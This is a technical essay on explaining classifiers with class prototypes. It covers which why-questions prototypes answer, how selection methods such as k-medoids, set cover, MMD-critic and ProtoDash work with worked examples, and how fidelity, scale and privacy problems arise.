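# Explaining classifiers by class prototypes, and the limits of "it looks like this"

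## What a prototype explanation is and which questions it is asked to answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A prototype explanation accounts for the classifier's output by showing one or a few typical members of the class it assigned. The method belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make machine-learned systems understandable to people. Researchers use prototypes for photographs, text and tables of data.

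Suppose a classifier sorts bird photographs into "waterbird" and "landbird". Someone gives it a picture of a brown bird standing at the edge of a pond, and it returns "waterbird". When she asks why, she gets another photograph, of a mallard floating on a lake, captioned "a typical waterbird".

Most people would find this a natural reply. She could have meant several things by "why", though, and whether the reply answers her depends on which she meant. She may have wanted to know what in her photograph produced the label. She may have expected "landbird" and wanted to know why the classifier chose "waterbird" instead. Or she may be deciding whether to use the classifier at all, and have tried one photograph only to find out what sort of picture it labels "waterbird".

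### Classifiers, black boxes and ways of explaining them

A classifier is a function $h$ that assigns to each input $x$ a label $h(x)$ from a fixed set. Engineers mostly obtain such functions by machine learning. They choose a general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a collection of labelled examples. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image network, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Anyone with the network could print out every operation that led it to label the pond photograph "waterbird", and this would be a complete account, but nobody could follow it. The paper describes this as a trade-off between completeness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes the system, and interpretability, meaning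 how well a person can understand it.

People call a classifier like this a black box in two different situations. In the first, an outsider can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the internals. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, calls this black-box access. In the second, all the internals can be inspected, but this does not help explain the classifier's behaviour. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in calling a system opaque to a particular person if that person does not know the elements that matter for explaining its behaviour. On this view, a loan-scoring system may be opaque to the clerk who operates it, the applicant whose data it processes and the engineer who built it, and each may still need different things explained.

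A model-agnostic explanation method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, while a model-specific method relies on the internals of one type of classifier. Post-hoc methods explain a classifier after training. Other methods build the explanation into the model, for instance with a classifier that stores a few prototypes and gives each new input the label of the nearest one.

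Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation describes why the classifier gave one input its label, while a global explanation describes how it treats a whole class or its whole input space. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) reserve "global" for a complete explanation that holds for any instance, a stricter standard that a handful of pictures will rarely meet.

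The best-known local explanations are feature attributions, which score each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. For the pond photograph, a feature attribution might give high scores to the pixels of the bill and scores near zero to those of the sky.

Two terms for the quality of an explanation sound alike and are easy to mix up. Fidelity applies where somebody has built a simple stand-in model $g$ to mimic the classifier. It is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

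$$\text{fidelity}(g,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i)=h(x_i)\big]$$

A set of prototypes can serve as a stand-in $g$ for the classifier $h$ if $g$ gives every input the label of its nearest prototype. If $g$ and $h$ agree on 95 of 100 test photographs, the fidelity of $g$ to $h$ is 0.95.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier used. Bodria and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a test of feature attributions. The tester removes the supposedly important features one after another, records the effect on the classifier's performance, and computes the correlation between the features' importance scores and these effects.

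High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose that in the test photographs every bird with webbed feet is on water and no other bird is. A stand-in that checks only for water will agree every time with a classifier that checks only for webbed feet. Its fidelity is perfect, but as an explanation it is wrong about which feature the classifier uses.

### Prototypes, criticisms and the psychology behind them

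A prototype is an example, real or generated, shown as typical of what the classifier puts in a class. For real examples, *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) defines prototypes formally as $m$ examples selected from a dataset of $n$, with $m$ far smaller than $n$, each carrying the label that the classifier assigned to it. So if the classifier labels photographs of herons in meadows "landbird", a heron in a meadow can be a prototype of "landbird", even though herons are waterbirds.

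In practice, people use the term more loosely than this. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain with real examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) observe that people usually select prototypes without consulting the model. Such prototypes give an overview of the dataset. To learn about the classifier from them, someone has to run it on them and look at the labels it predicts.

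A criticism is a real example that the prototypes represent badly, and it is shown beside them. If the prototypes of "waterbird" are all swimming ducks, a good criticism would be a gull in flight or a penguin on ice. Without it, a viewer would probably think the class is narrower than it is.

The idea of explaining a class by its typical members has roots in psychology. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, arguing that a category has central and peripheral members and that belonging to it is a matter of degree, not of meeting a strict definition. In a 1975 study, she asked 200 American college students to rate how good an example of furniture various items were. Chair and sofa ranked highest, while lamp came 31st and telephone 60th. People are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a less typical species is. The main rival is exemplar theory, which holds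 that people keep no summary of a category and instead compare a new thing with the individual members they remember. It better explains how people classify unusual members such as penguins, whose features would be averaged away in a summary. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer reported experiments supporting exemplar theory in 1978, but later results have been mixed, and people may well use both methods.

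Psychologists usually contrast prototype theory with exemplar theory, and in that contrast a prototype is an abstract summary. The prototypes of explainable AI are mostly actual photographs or records, so they are closer to what psychologists call exemplars. More importantly, both theories concern how people categorise. Poché and colleagues cite the fit with human reasoning as a reason that examples make natural and intuitive explanations, but that is a claim about the person who reads the explanation and does not imply anything about how a trained network arrives at "waterbird".

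### Three questions that begin with "why"

Philosophers of science have long treated an explanation as the answer to a why-question. For example, "Because a rock was thrown at it" answers "Why did the window shatter?" Räz adopts this as a working definition and traces it to Sylvain Bromberger and Bas van Fraassen. He calls it a first approximation, since people also ask for explanations without asking "why". The definition is useful here because it lets us check whether an explanation answers the question that was asked. The woman with the pond photograph could be asking any of three questions.

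**The single-case question**, such as "why did this photograph get the label 'waterbird'?", asks for a local explanation. Räz points out that unless someone narrows the question, it in principle covers the whole history that led to the output, including the training data and how they were collected. For a very simple classifier, such as a linear formula with a few variables, one can answer by writing out the formula, but for ResNet someone has to select what to include in the explanation.

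**The contrastive question** is "why 'waterbird' rather than 'landbird'?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls the alternative the foil, and people often leave it unstated. The experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) support the view that people who answer a why-question infer the foil the asker had in mind by considering what stands out once the outcome is known. Those experiments concerned people's actions in particular situations, so applying the result to image labels is a guess. The foil is obvious when there are only two classes, but with two hundred species it could be almost any of the others, and an explainer who picks the wrong one will not answer the question the person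 meant.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical alternative, from "why P but Q?", where P and Q both happened in different situations. An example of the second question is why the bird classifier labeled this photograph "waterbird" when it labeled yesterday's photograph of the same bird "landbird". A useful answer to such a question has to mention a difference between the two inputs.

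Räz disagrees with Miller that every explanation is contrastive. He also worries that, in practice, asking a contrastive question rules out some answers. Someone who asks which small changes to her input would have changed the label takes the classifier as given, so she doesn't ask whether her bank or hospital should use a different one. Räz therefore thinks an open-ended question is sometimes better.

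**The class question** is "what does the classifier count as a waterbird, in general?" Answering it requires a global explanation, which need not refer to any particular photograph. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, builds her analysis around a version of this question, namely why a given classifier puts certain images in the class "robin". She stresses that this concerns how the classifier actually classifies images, which may differ from the truth about robins. *ProToMEx* (2026) similarly defines a global explanation as a description of the classifier's general behaviour for an entire class. The explanation consists of several prototypical profiles, each a pattern of feature values that the classifier associates with the label. Gilpin and colleagues make a comparable distinction for neural networks, between explaining why an input led to an output and explaining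 what information the network contains.

### Where a class prototype fits

The picture of the mallard is enough to answer the class question, which is what kind of thing the class contains. It is an example of what the label "waterbird" covers, chosen because it is typical, and a few more pictures plus a criticism or two would show how far the class extends. Karolczak (2025), in slides for a talk, likewise describes global prototype explanations as a help in understanding what each class looks like to the model. Mann wants an answer to also identify the features on which the label depends, and she notes that viewers have to work out for themselves which of a prototype's many features it is meant to show.

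One prototype is not enough to answer the contrastive question. For users who ask "why not?", the design guide *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) recommends showing prototypical examples that had the alternative outcome. The woman at the pond would then also see a typical landbird, such as a sparrow on a branch, and could compare her photograph with both prototypes to look for the difference that affected the classification.

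The single-case question is where the trouble starts, because the mallard is not her photograph and the reply does not mention her photograph. To get from the one to the other she has to supply a step. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The mallard picture is typical of what the classifier labels "waterbird".
2. Her photograph resembles the mallard picture in the respects that matter to the classifier.
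3. Therefore the classifier labelled her photograph "waterbird" because of those respects.

The explanation supplies the first premise but not the middle one, which a viewer tends to fill in from whatever resemblance she notices. Poché and colleagues give the example of two things that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters when the model is using the shape. In the pond example, the relevant resemblance could be in the bird's bill, its posture or the water. Karolczak words the local explanation as a comparison, in which the input belongs to its class because it is more similar to one prototype than to another. This wording exposes the missing premise, since the explanation depends on what "similar" means and on who or what is measuring it.

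The literature is inconsistent about whether prototypes explain a classifier as a whole (global explanation), a single prediction (local explanation), or both. Poché and colleagues list them as a format for global explanation. Karolczak and Stefanowski give them both roles. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, using a bank of questions that users might ask, and matched each question with the methods that could answer it. They put prototypical examples under "Why", the question about a single prediction.

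Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Liao and colleagues define a prototypical example as one that is similar to the input and has the same outcome as the prediction. Unlike the mallard, such an example is found by starting from the pond photograph, and it might be another brown bird at another pond, which need not be typical of waterbirds. An example chosen this way does bear on the input, though it needs the same premise about resemblance. Both this mapping and the one in the design guide rest on literature reviews and the opinions of a few specialists (four and five, respectively), so they record what experts think a prototype is good for.

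A prototype explanation assumes that the input resembles the prototype, and whether this is true depends largely on the classifier. If the classifier labels each input by its nearest stored prototype, the assumption is true by construction, provided that the explanation shows the prototype that was nearest by the classifier's own measure. A person comparing the two pictures may still see a different resemblance. If the classifier works in any other way, the prototype was introduced only after training, and anyone who offers it as the reason for a single label has to establish the resemblance separately.

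## Choosing prototypes from the data

Explaining a trained classifier by prototypes usually means picking a handful of inputs to show from a large collection. This takes five steps: labeling the inputs with the classifier, choosing a way to measure how different two inputs are, deciding how many prototypes to show, running a selection algorithm, and checking how much of each class the chosen prototypes cover. Most published methods concern the selection algorithm, but a bad choice of labels or difference measure can spoil the result whichever algorithm is used.

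### Labels from the classifier

The first step is to run the classifier on every input and group the inputs by the label it returns. Most datasets already come with labels that people wrote, but prototypes chosen using those labels would describe the data, not the classifier.

Suppose the bird classifier labels anything near water "waterbird", and the collection includes 60 photographs of sparrows and crows beside ponds. If we sort the collection by the true labels, those 60 go under "landbird". The "waterbird" group then contains only ducks, gulls and herons, and its prototypes look just like those of a much better classifier. If we sort by the classifier's labels instead, the 60 photographs go under "waterbird", and one of them may be chosen as a prototype.

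Several selection methods began as tools for understanding a dataset, without a classifier. Bodria and colleagues call one of them, MMD-critic, a "before the model" method because it looks only at how the data are distributed. Such a method can still explain a classifier if it is given the classifier's labels. Another option, which Poché and colleagues suggest, is to run the classifier only on the examples already chosen. The prototypes are unlikely to reveal many of its mistakes, because classifiers tend to get typical cases right. Most of the mistakes found this way will be among the criticisms, the examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

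The choice of inputs also matters. A flexible classifier often labels its training examples almost perfectly, so sorting them by predicted label gives nearly the same groups as sorting them by true label. Its mistakes are more likely to appear on new inputs like those it will classify in use.

### A distance between inputs

Every selection method needs a number $d(x,x')$ that measures how different two inputs are. For a table of numbers, this is usually the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between columns. This distance depends heavily on the units. For example, a 30-year-old loan applicant with an income of 30,000 is at a distance of about 104 from a 60-year-old who earns 30,100, but about 1,000 from a 31-year-old who earns 31,000, so the 60-year-old counts as the closer match. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes this problem, but it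 also gives every column equal weight, including columns the classifier ignores.

Distance is also hard to measure well for other kinds of data. A table may contain occupations, and there is no obvious distance between a plumber and a nurse. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper on prototypes for tabular data, point out that standard distances do not capture functional similarity, meaning whether the model treats two records as alike. They add that distances become unreliable in tables with very many columns, because all pairs of records are about equally far apart. In a photograph, moving a bird a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value but nothing that matters to a viewer.

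A distance computed on the raw inputs is also limited because it does not depend on the classifier. Poché and colleagues argue that, in methods that retrieve similar examples, distances in the input space reveal more about the data than about how the model works. One remedy is to derive the distance from the model itself, which researchers have done in two main ways.

The first is for tree ensembles, such as random forests. A decision tree puts an input through a series of questions about its features until it arrives at an end point, called a leaf, and an ensemble combines the verdicts of many trees. Two inputs are close in tree space if they often arrive at the same leaf:

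$$d(x,x')=1-\frac{\text{number of trees in which } x \text{ and } x' \text{ share a leaf}}{\text{number of trees}}$$

Karolczak works through an example with three trees and three inputs. A and B share a leaf in one tree, so their distance is 2/3, as is the distance between B and C. A and C share a leaf in two trees, so their distance is 1/3. An advantage of this distance is that it isn't affected by columns that no tree uses, or by whether the table records income in pounds or pence, as long as the trees' thresholds are in the same unit. It also guarantees that two inputs at distance zero get the same label, because they share a leaf in every tree.

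The second way is for neural networks. The layers of a network turn a picture into successive lists of numbers, and the last list before the final classification is often called the embedding. Writing $e(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, one can use

$$d(x,x')=\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert$$

so that two photographs are close if the network has come to represent them in a similar way. There are variants, including the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and distances that weight each input feature by its importance to the model. Poché and colleagues report no agreement on which works best, and doubt whether any of them faithfully reflects how a network operates.

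Distances like these tie the selection to the classifier, so the method is no longer fully model-agnostic. Someone with only black-box access to the classifier cannot see its leaves or embeddings, but can use a distance on the raw inputs or on the embeddings of a downloadable network. For photographs, the downloaded network often gives more sensible neighbours than the raw inputs do, but they are neighbours in that network's embedding, not the classifier's.

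### How many prototypes

There are three common ways to choose the number of prototypes. The explainer can fix it in advance, for example at three per class. She can let the algorithm add prototypes until another one brings little improvement. Or she can set a radius within which a prototype counts as representing its neighbours, and use as many prototypes as that requires.

We can compare these, and the selection methods, by hand on a very small class. Suppose the classifier has put five inputs in a class, each described by a single number: 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The distance between two inputs is the absolute difference between their values. Most people would probably see two groups in this class and want one prototype from each.

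### k-medoids

A medoid is a member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. The k-medoids problem generalises this to $k$ prototypes. As Karolczak and Stefanowski write it in *Alike Parts*, the aim is to choose a set $P$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$f(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P} d(x_i,p)$$

The score for a set of prototypes is the sum of the distances from each input to its nearest prototype. Trying every possible set takes too long on real data, so most implementations are greedy, adding one prototype at a time and always choosing the one that lowers the sum most.

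With a single prototype, the five values give totals of 20, 17, 16, 22 and 25, so the greedy algorithm starts with 3. Adding either 9 or 10 then reduces the total to 4. If the algorithm adds 9, it ends with 3 and 9, but the pair 2 and 9 has a total of only 3. The algorithm chose 3 over 2 because the first prototype had to represent all five inputs, including the two large values. Once 9 is in the set, 2 represents the small values better, but a greedy algorithm does not revisit earlier choices. Some implementations add a second phase that tries swapping each prototype for a non-prototype, which here would replace 3 with 2.

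The same sum helps in choosing the number of prototypes. The lowest achievable totals for one, two, three, four and five prototypes are 16, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding a second prototype reduces the total by 13, but each one after that reduces it by only 1. Two is a good place to stop, because a reduction of 1 is about what we get just from the new prototype having distance zero to itself.

*SM-A* and *A-PETE* are greedy k-medoid methods that use the tree-space distance. *Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) introduced the approach behind SM-A and presented it as the first prototype search to use the similarity learned by a tree ensemble. At each step, SM-A adds the prototype that most improves the k-medoid objective, whichever class it comes from, and the user has to set the number of prototypes. *A-PETE* (2024) instead stops automatically when the relative improvement falls below a threshold. In its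 experiments, a classifier that labels each input by the nearest prototype had almost the same balanced accuracy with either method on half of the datasets. On the others, the differences were one or two percentage points, in both directions. Automatic stopping therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Covering a class with balls

k-medoids looks at one class at a time when someone runs it within classes, and it can pick a prototype that lies right among members of another class. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, proposed a method that takes the other classes into account. They draw a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each candidate and say that the candidate covers whatever lies inside. Good prototypes for a class should cover as many of its members as possible and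 as few members of other classes as possible, and there should not be many of them. Put together, these give a quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_i \xi_i+\sum_i \eta_i+\lambda\,|P|$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of input $i$'s own class covers it and 0 otherwise, $\eta_i$ is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover it, and $|P|$ is the total number of prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani usually set the penalty $\lambda$ per prototype to $1/n$, which is so small that it only breaks ties between solutions that cover the inputs equally well.

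This is a version of the set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact algorithm. They tried two approximations and preferred the greedy one. At each step, it scores every candidate by the number of class members the candidate would newly cover, minus the number of outsiders in its ball, minus $\lambda$. It adds the candidate with the highest score and stops when no score is positive.

In the five-value class with a radius of 1.5 and $\lambda=1/5$, the ball around 2 contains 1, 2 and 3, for a gain of 2.8. No other candidate gains more than 1.8. The algorithm takes 2, then 9 or 10 for a gain of 1.8, and then stops because every input is covered. Nobody specified the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm found two because of the choice of radius. With a radius of 0.5, each input covers only itself and all five become prototypes. With a radius of 7.5, the ball around 3 contains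 the whole class and 3 is the only prototype.

Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 small images of handwritten digits from US postal codes, using a distance measure that ignores the thickness and slant of the strokes. The first prototype the algorithm chose was a "1" that covered 986 of the 1,005 ones in the data and wrongly covered four other digits. In the solution with the lowest error on test images, seven prototypes were enough for all the ones, whereas the method kept 661 of the 731 twos as prototypes. Handwritten twos vary much more than ones, and because all the balls have the same size, a more varied class gets more prototypes. The number of prototypes in each class therefore indicates how varied the class is. K-medoids does not provide this information, because the user decides how many prototypes each class gets.

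That solution had 3,372 prototypes. Labelling each test image by its nearest prototype gave an error of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% when using every training image. But 3,372 digits are too many to look through, and every prototype after the first 458 covered no training image but itself. The greedy algorithm ranks the prototypes as it selects them, so Bien and Tibshirani could display just the first 88. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 would have stopped the algorithm before it added prototypes that cover only themselves.

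They used the digits' true labels because they wanted to help specialists understand a dataset. The procedure is the same with a classifier's labels. It needs only a table of pairwise distances, so they could also run it on proteins, which are strings of amino acids and have no natural coordinates.

### Matching the whole distribution

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey what a complicated dataset is like, and that people need criticisms as well. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses both. It replaces the distance with a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of similarity that is highest when $x$ and $y$ are the same and falls as they move apart. It then compares the prototypes as a group with the data as a group, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $n$ inputs $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes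 $p_j$,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(p_j,p_{j'})-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{j,i}k(p_j,x_i)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})$$

The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, so it penalises near-duplicates. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many inputs. The last term depends only on the data, so it is the same for every choice of prototypes.

For the five values, we use $k(x,y)=e^{-|x-y|}$. The pair 2 and 9 gives $0.500-0.622+0.300\approx 0.178$, and the pair 3 and 9 gives $0.501-0.576+0.300\approx 0.225$, so the first pair has the lower MMD. Greedy selection also finds this pair. It starts with 2, which has close neighbours on both sides, and then adds 9. The values 9 and 10 barely influence the choice of a prototype for the small values, because similarity under this kernel has almost vanished at a distance of six or seven. The result differs from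 k-medoids because more distant inputs matter less with this kernel, whereas they matter more in k-medoids.

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses what is called the witness function:

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}k(x,p_j)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the average similarity of $x$ to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A high positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the inputs around $x$, and a negative value means that they overrepresent them. The method picks as criticisms inputs where $w$ is far from zero in either direction, with an extra condition that keeps the criticisms from all being alike.

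With 2 and 9 as prototypes, the remaining values 1, 3 and 10 score 0.117, 0.116 and 0.090, so none stands out as a criticism. Suppose the classifier also puts a sixth input, with a value of 100, in the class. The prototypes stay the same, the new input scores 0.167 and no other non-prototype scores above 0.067. A viewer shown 2 and 9 as prototypes and 100 as a criticism would learn that the classifier also puts something very different in this class. She could then ask whether it is a rare but legitimate member, a typing error or a mistake by the classifier.

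MMD-critic treats its prototypes as equals, although one may stand for thousands of inputs and another for a few dozen. ProtoDash, the method of *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives each prototype a non-negative weight. Let $\mu_j$ be the average similarity of candidate $j$ to the data. The weights $w_j$ should make this quantity as large as possible:

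$$l(w)=\sum_j w_j\mu_j-\frac12\sum_{j,j'}w_jw_{j'}\,k(x_j,x_{j'})$$

At each step, ProtoDash computes $\mu_j-\sum_{j'}k(x_j,x_{j'})w_{j'}$ for every candidate. This is the part of the candidate's similarity to the data that the current weighted prototypes do not yet account for. ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest value and then recalculates all the weights. The slower ProtoGreedy computes the full improvement each candidate would bring before choosing one. Both stop when they reach a preset number of prototypes or when the improvement becomes too small.

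On the original five values, ProtoDash also selects 2 and then 9, with weights of about 0.347 and 0.274. These weights are 56% and 44% of the total, close to the three-to-two split between the groups. An explainer could print such percentages under the pictures so that viewers don't assume a rare type of waterbird is as common as a duck. The percentages only approximate each group's share of the data, because a tightly packed group gets more weight than a scattered group of the same size.

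ProtoDash can also draw its candidates from one dataset and match them to another. Bien and Tibshirani's method is similarly flexible, since it accepts any finite set of points as candidates, including unlabelled inputs and cluster averages. An average is not a real example, however, and the averaged digit images were blurrier and less varied than the real ones.

### Checking coverage and fidelity

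After choosing the prototypes, the explainer needs to know how well they represent the rest of the class. The simplest check is to count how many inputs have each prototype as their nearest, and to look at the inputs that are furthest from their nearest prototype. This takes a few minutes and reveals most of the serious problems.

The standard numerical test is the fidelity of the nearest-prototype stand-in described earlier. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski ran this test on held-out inputs for three selection methods, using random forests trained on six tabular datasets. G-KM is a greedy k-medoid method that selects the same number of prototypes for every class. The prototype figures here are for the methods without the feature-importance term that the paper later adds. The last column gives the best of three simple models (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree)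 that they trained to imitate the same forest.

| Dataset | A-PETE | G-KM | SM-A | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Quality | 0.787 | 0.932 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
| Australia Rain | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.893 | 0.932 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Diabetes | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.890 |
| Passenger Satisfaction | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.913 |
| Wine Quality | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.705 |

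A-PETE's fidelity, the share of test inputs on which its prototypes give the same label as the forest, ranges from 0.760 on the wine data to 1.000 on the breast cancer data. On the apple data, a decision tree imitates the forest better than the prototypes from either A-PETE or SM-A. The paper reports the highest fidelity after tuning on the test inputs themselves, so fidelity on new data would probably be somewhat lower.

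A set of prototypes can have high fidelity and still explain a classifier poorly. If a classifier labels 90 of every 100 photographs "landbird", a single sparrow prototype has a fidelity of 0.90 but gives no information about waterbirds. Reporting fidelity separately for each class exposes this problem. The number of prototypes also matters, because a set that contains most of the training data will usually score very well but is useless as an explanation.

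The stand-in in *Alike Parts* also finds the nearest prototype by the tree-space distance. This requires sending each new input through the forest to see which leaves it reaches, so the stand-in still depends heavily on the forest. The fidelity of 0.930 on the rain data means the nearest prototype in tree space usually has the right label. A person who judges by eye which prototype is most like a new record may pick a different one and get a different answer.

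*A-PETE* takes the accuracy of its prototypes as a sign that they may capture essential information for imitating the forest's decision-making. The prototypes do imitate the forest's decisions, but this doesn't show why the forest makes them. Comparing whole records with prototypes makes the reasons even harder to identify. Suppose a bank's records contain only older homeowners with high incomes, whom the classifier approves, and younger tenants with low incomes, whom it refuses. Using one prototype from each group gives a fidelity of 1.000 whether the classifier looks at income, age or housing.

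### Replacing the classifier with its prototypes

One way to close the gap between the stand-in and the classifier is to use the stand-in as the classifier. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called KMEx. KMEx keeps the part of a trained network that produces the embedding and removes the final part that turns the embedding into a label. Within each class, it runs k-means, a clustering algorithm whose cluster centres are averages, on the embeddings of the training images. The centres are the prototypes, and a new image gets the label of the nearest one. Since a centre is a list of numbers, KMEx displays the training image closest to it.

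Gautam and colleagues state that KMEx is not a post-hoc method, because the converted model computes its predictions differently from the original. KMEx therefore explains the converted model, whose predictions come from the nearest prototype by construction. A hospital that kept using the original model could not use these explanations for its predictions.

The conversion reduces accuracy very little. In tests with ResNet34, a smaller relative of the image network described earlier, accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points on any of seven sets of images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, it went from 85.6% to 85.3%. This is a decent case for deploying the converted model if the explanations matter. But two models with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes. Based on these two figures alone, the original and converted networks could disagree on as many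 as 29% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Anyone who wants to present the prototypes as an explanation of the original network should measure how often the two agree image by image.

The new model is also only partly transparent. Anyone can follow its last step, which compares embeddings, but the network that produces them is as hard to understand as before. We can identify the nearest prototype, but we can't explain why the network placed the input close to it.

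### How a selection goes wrong

Too few prototypes make a class look narrower than it is. If the explainer allows only one prototype for the five-value class, k-medoids picks 3, and a reader would not guess that the class also contains 9 and 10. The usual signs are low fidelity for that class, a large group of inputs far from every prototype, and criticisms that resemble each other, which usually mean that a whole group lacks a prototype. But Karolczak and Stefanowski note in their position paper that the better-performing methods tend to produce more prototypes than a person can keep in mind, and that researchers have yet to establish how many a reader of tabular data can handle. Until they do, it seems sensible to present the prototypes in order of the number of inputs they represent and let the reader stop when she has seen enough.

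The scale can be wrong because of the units of a column, the radius of the balls or the kernel. The kernel $e^{-|x-y|}$ suited the values 1 to 10, but it would not work for incomes in pounds, because two applicants who earn 30,000 and 30,100 would have a similarity of practically zero. Each applicant would then resemble only herself, and the method would have no basis for choosing one prototype over another. If the scale is too coarse, all the points resemble each other and the prototypes no longer reflect the groups. Prototypes that cover only themselves are a sign that the scale is too fine. Another sign of a wrong scale is that the prototypes differ in only one column, usually the one with the largest numbers. It is worth repeating the selection at half and at double the scale. If the prototypes change completely, the explainer should not describe them as typical of the class.

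Outliers affect the methods differently. With the value 100 added to the class, k-medoids with two prototypes chooses 100 as one of them. Without 100 as a prototype, the total distance would increase by at least 90, which is more than all the other distances combined, so the other five inputs have to share the prototype 3. The set-cover method with a radius of 1.5 still chooses 2 and 9, and adds 100 as a third prototype that covers only itself, unless $\lambda$ is above 1. MMD-critic keeps 2 and 9 as prototypes and makes 100 a criticism, where a viewer would expect to find it. A prototype that is nearest to very few inputs may therefore be an outlier, which may still be worth including in the explanation as a criticism.

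Prototypes can expose private information even when the selection has worked perfectly, because a real prototype from a hospital's data is a patient's record. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that displaying such records carries serious risks under data protection law such as the EU's GDPR. They name two kinds of attack. In membership inference, an attacker works out that a particular person was in the training data, which is damaging if the data came from, say, an HIV clinic. In a linkage attack, the attacker matches the record with another source to identify the person. Deleting the name does not prevent this, because an age, a postcode and an unusual diagnosis can be enough to identify someone. Criticisms are probably more dangerous than prototypes, since unusual people are easier to recognise.

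For tabular data, Bodria and colleagues describe a method that uses microaggregation to group similar records, then shows a representative of each group with a small decision tree for the cases around it. Karolczak and Stefanowski list synthetic prototypes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy as future work. A simpler option is to use a method that accepts a separate pool of candidates. A hospital could ask some patients for permission to show their records, and choose prototypes for the whole dataset only from those who agree. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the hospital would have to check the coverage again on the full data.

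## Generating a prototype from the classifier itself

Choosing a prototype from data requires examples and permission to show them. A hospital that has neither can still generate a prototype from its classifier, because the classifier also gives outputs for inputs that nobody has recorded. A computer can search the possible inputs for one that the classifier puts in the class with high confidence. Researchers call this search activation maximisation and the resulting pictures feature visualisations. They often make these pictures for units inside a neural network as well as for classes.

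### Searching for the input

Most classifiers compute a probability $p(C\mid x)$ for every class $C$ and return the class with the highest one. In a tutorial on the subject, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define a prototype of $C$ as an input that solves

$$\max_x\;\log p(C\mid x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The first term grows with the classifier's confidence. The second penalizes the squared length of $x$, the sum of its squared feature values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many classifiers become more confident as feature values become more extreme, so without a penalty the search might never end.

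The search starts from an arbitrary input, which for photographs is usually random noise. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, a list of how quickly the objective changes as each feature increases. It then moves the input a short way in that direction:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\big(\nabla_x\log p(C\mid x)-2\lambda x\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the search stops when the gradient is nearly zero. The calculation is much the same as in training a network, except that here the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.

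We can follow the search by hand with two features and $\lambda=0.05$. Suppose a logistic classifier computes the weighted sum $2x_1+x_2$, called the logit, and converts it into the probability of $C$ with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. It puts an input in $C$ when the logit is positive. At the starting point $(0,0)$, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient is $(1,\,0.5)$. With a step size of 1, the input moves to $(1,\,0.5)$, then to about $(1.05,\,0.53)$, and eventually settles at about $(1.13,\,0.56)$, where the probability is 0.94.

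The prototype has the same proportions as the weights, 2 to 1. This happens for any logistic classifier, because the first term always pushes the input in the direction of the weights and the penalty pulls it straight back towards zero. A feature the classifier ignores has a value of zero in the prototype. So in this case the prototype shows which features matter to the classifier and their relative importance.

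The penalty also affects the result. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.005 moves the prototype out to $(1.87,\,0.93)$. Recording $x_1$ in a unit ten times smaller reduces its weight to 0.2 and makes its value in the prototype a fifth of that of $x_2$, although the classifier's output for every case stays the same.

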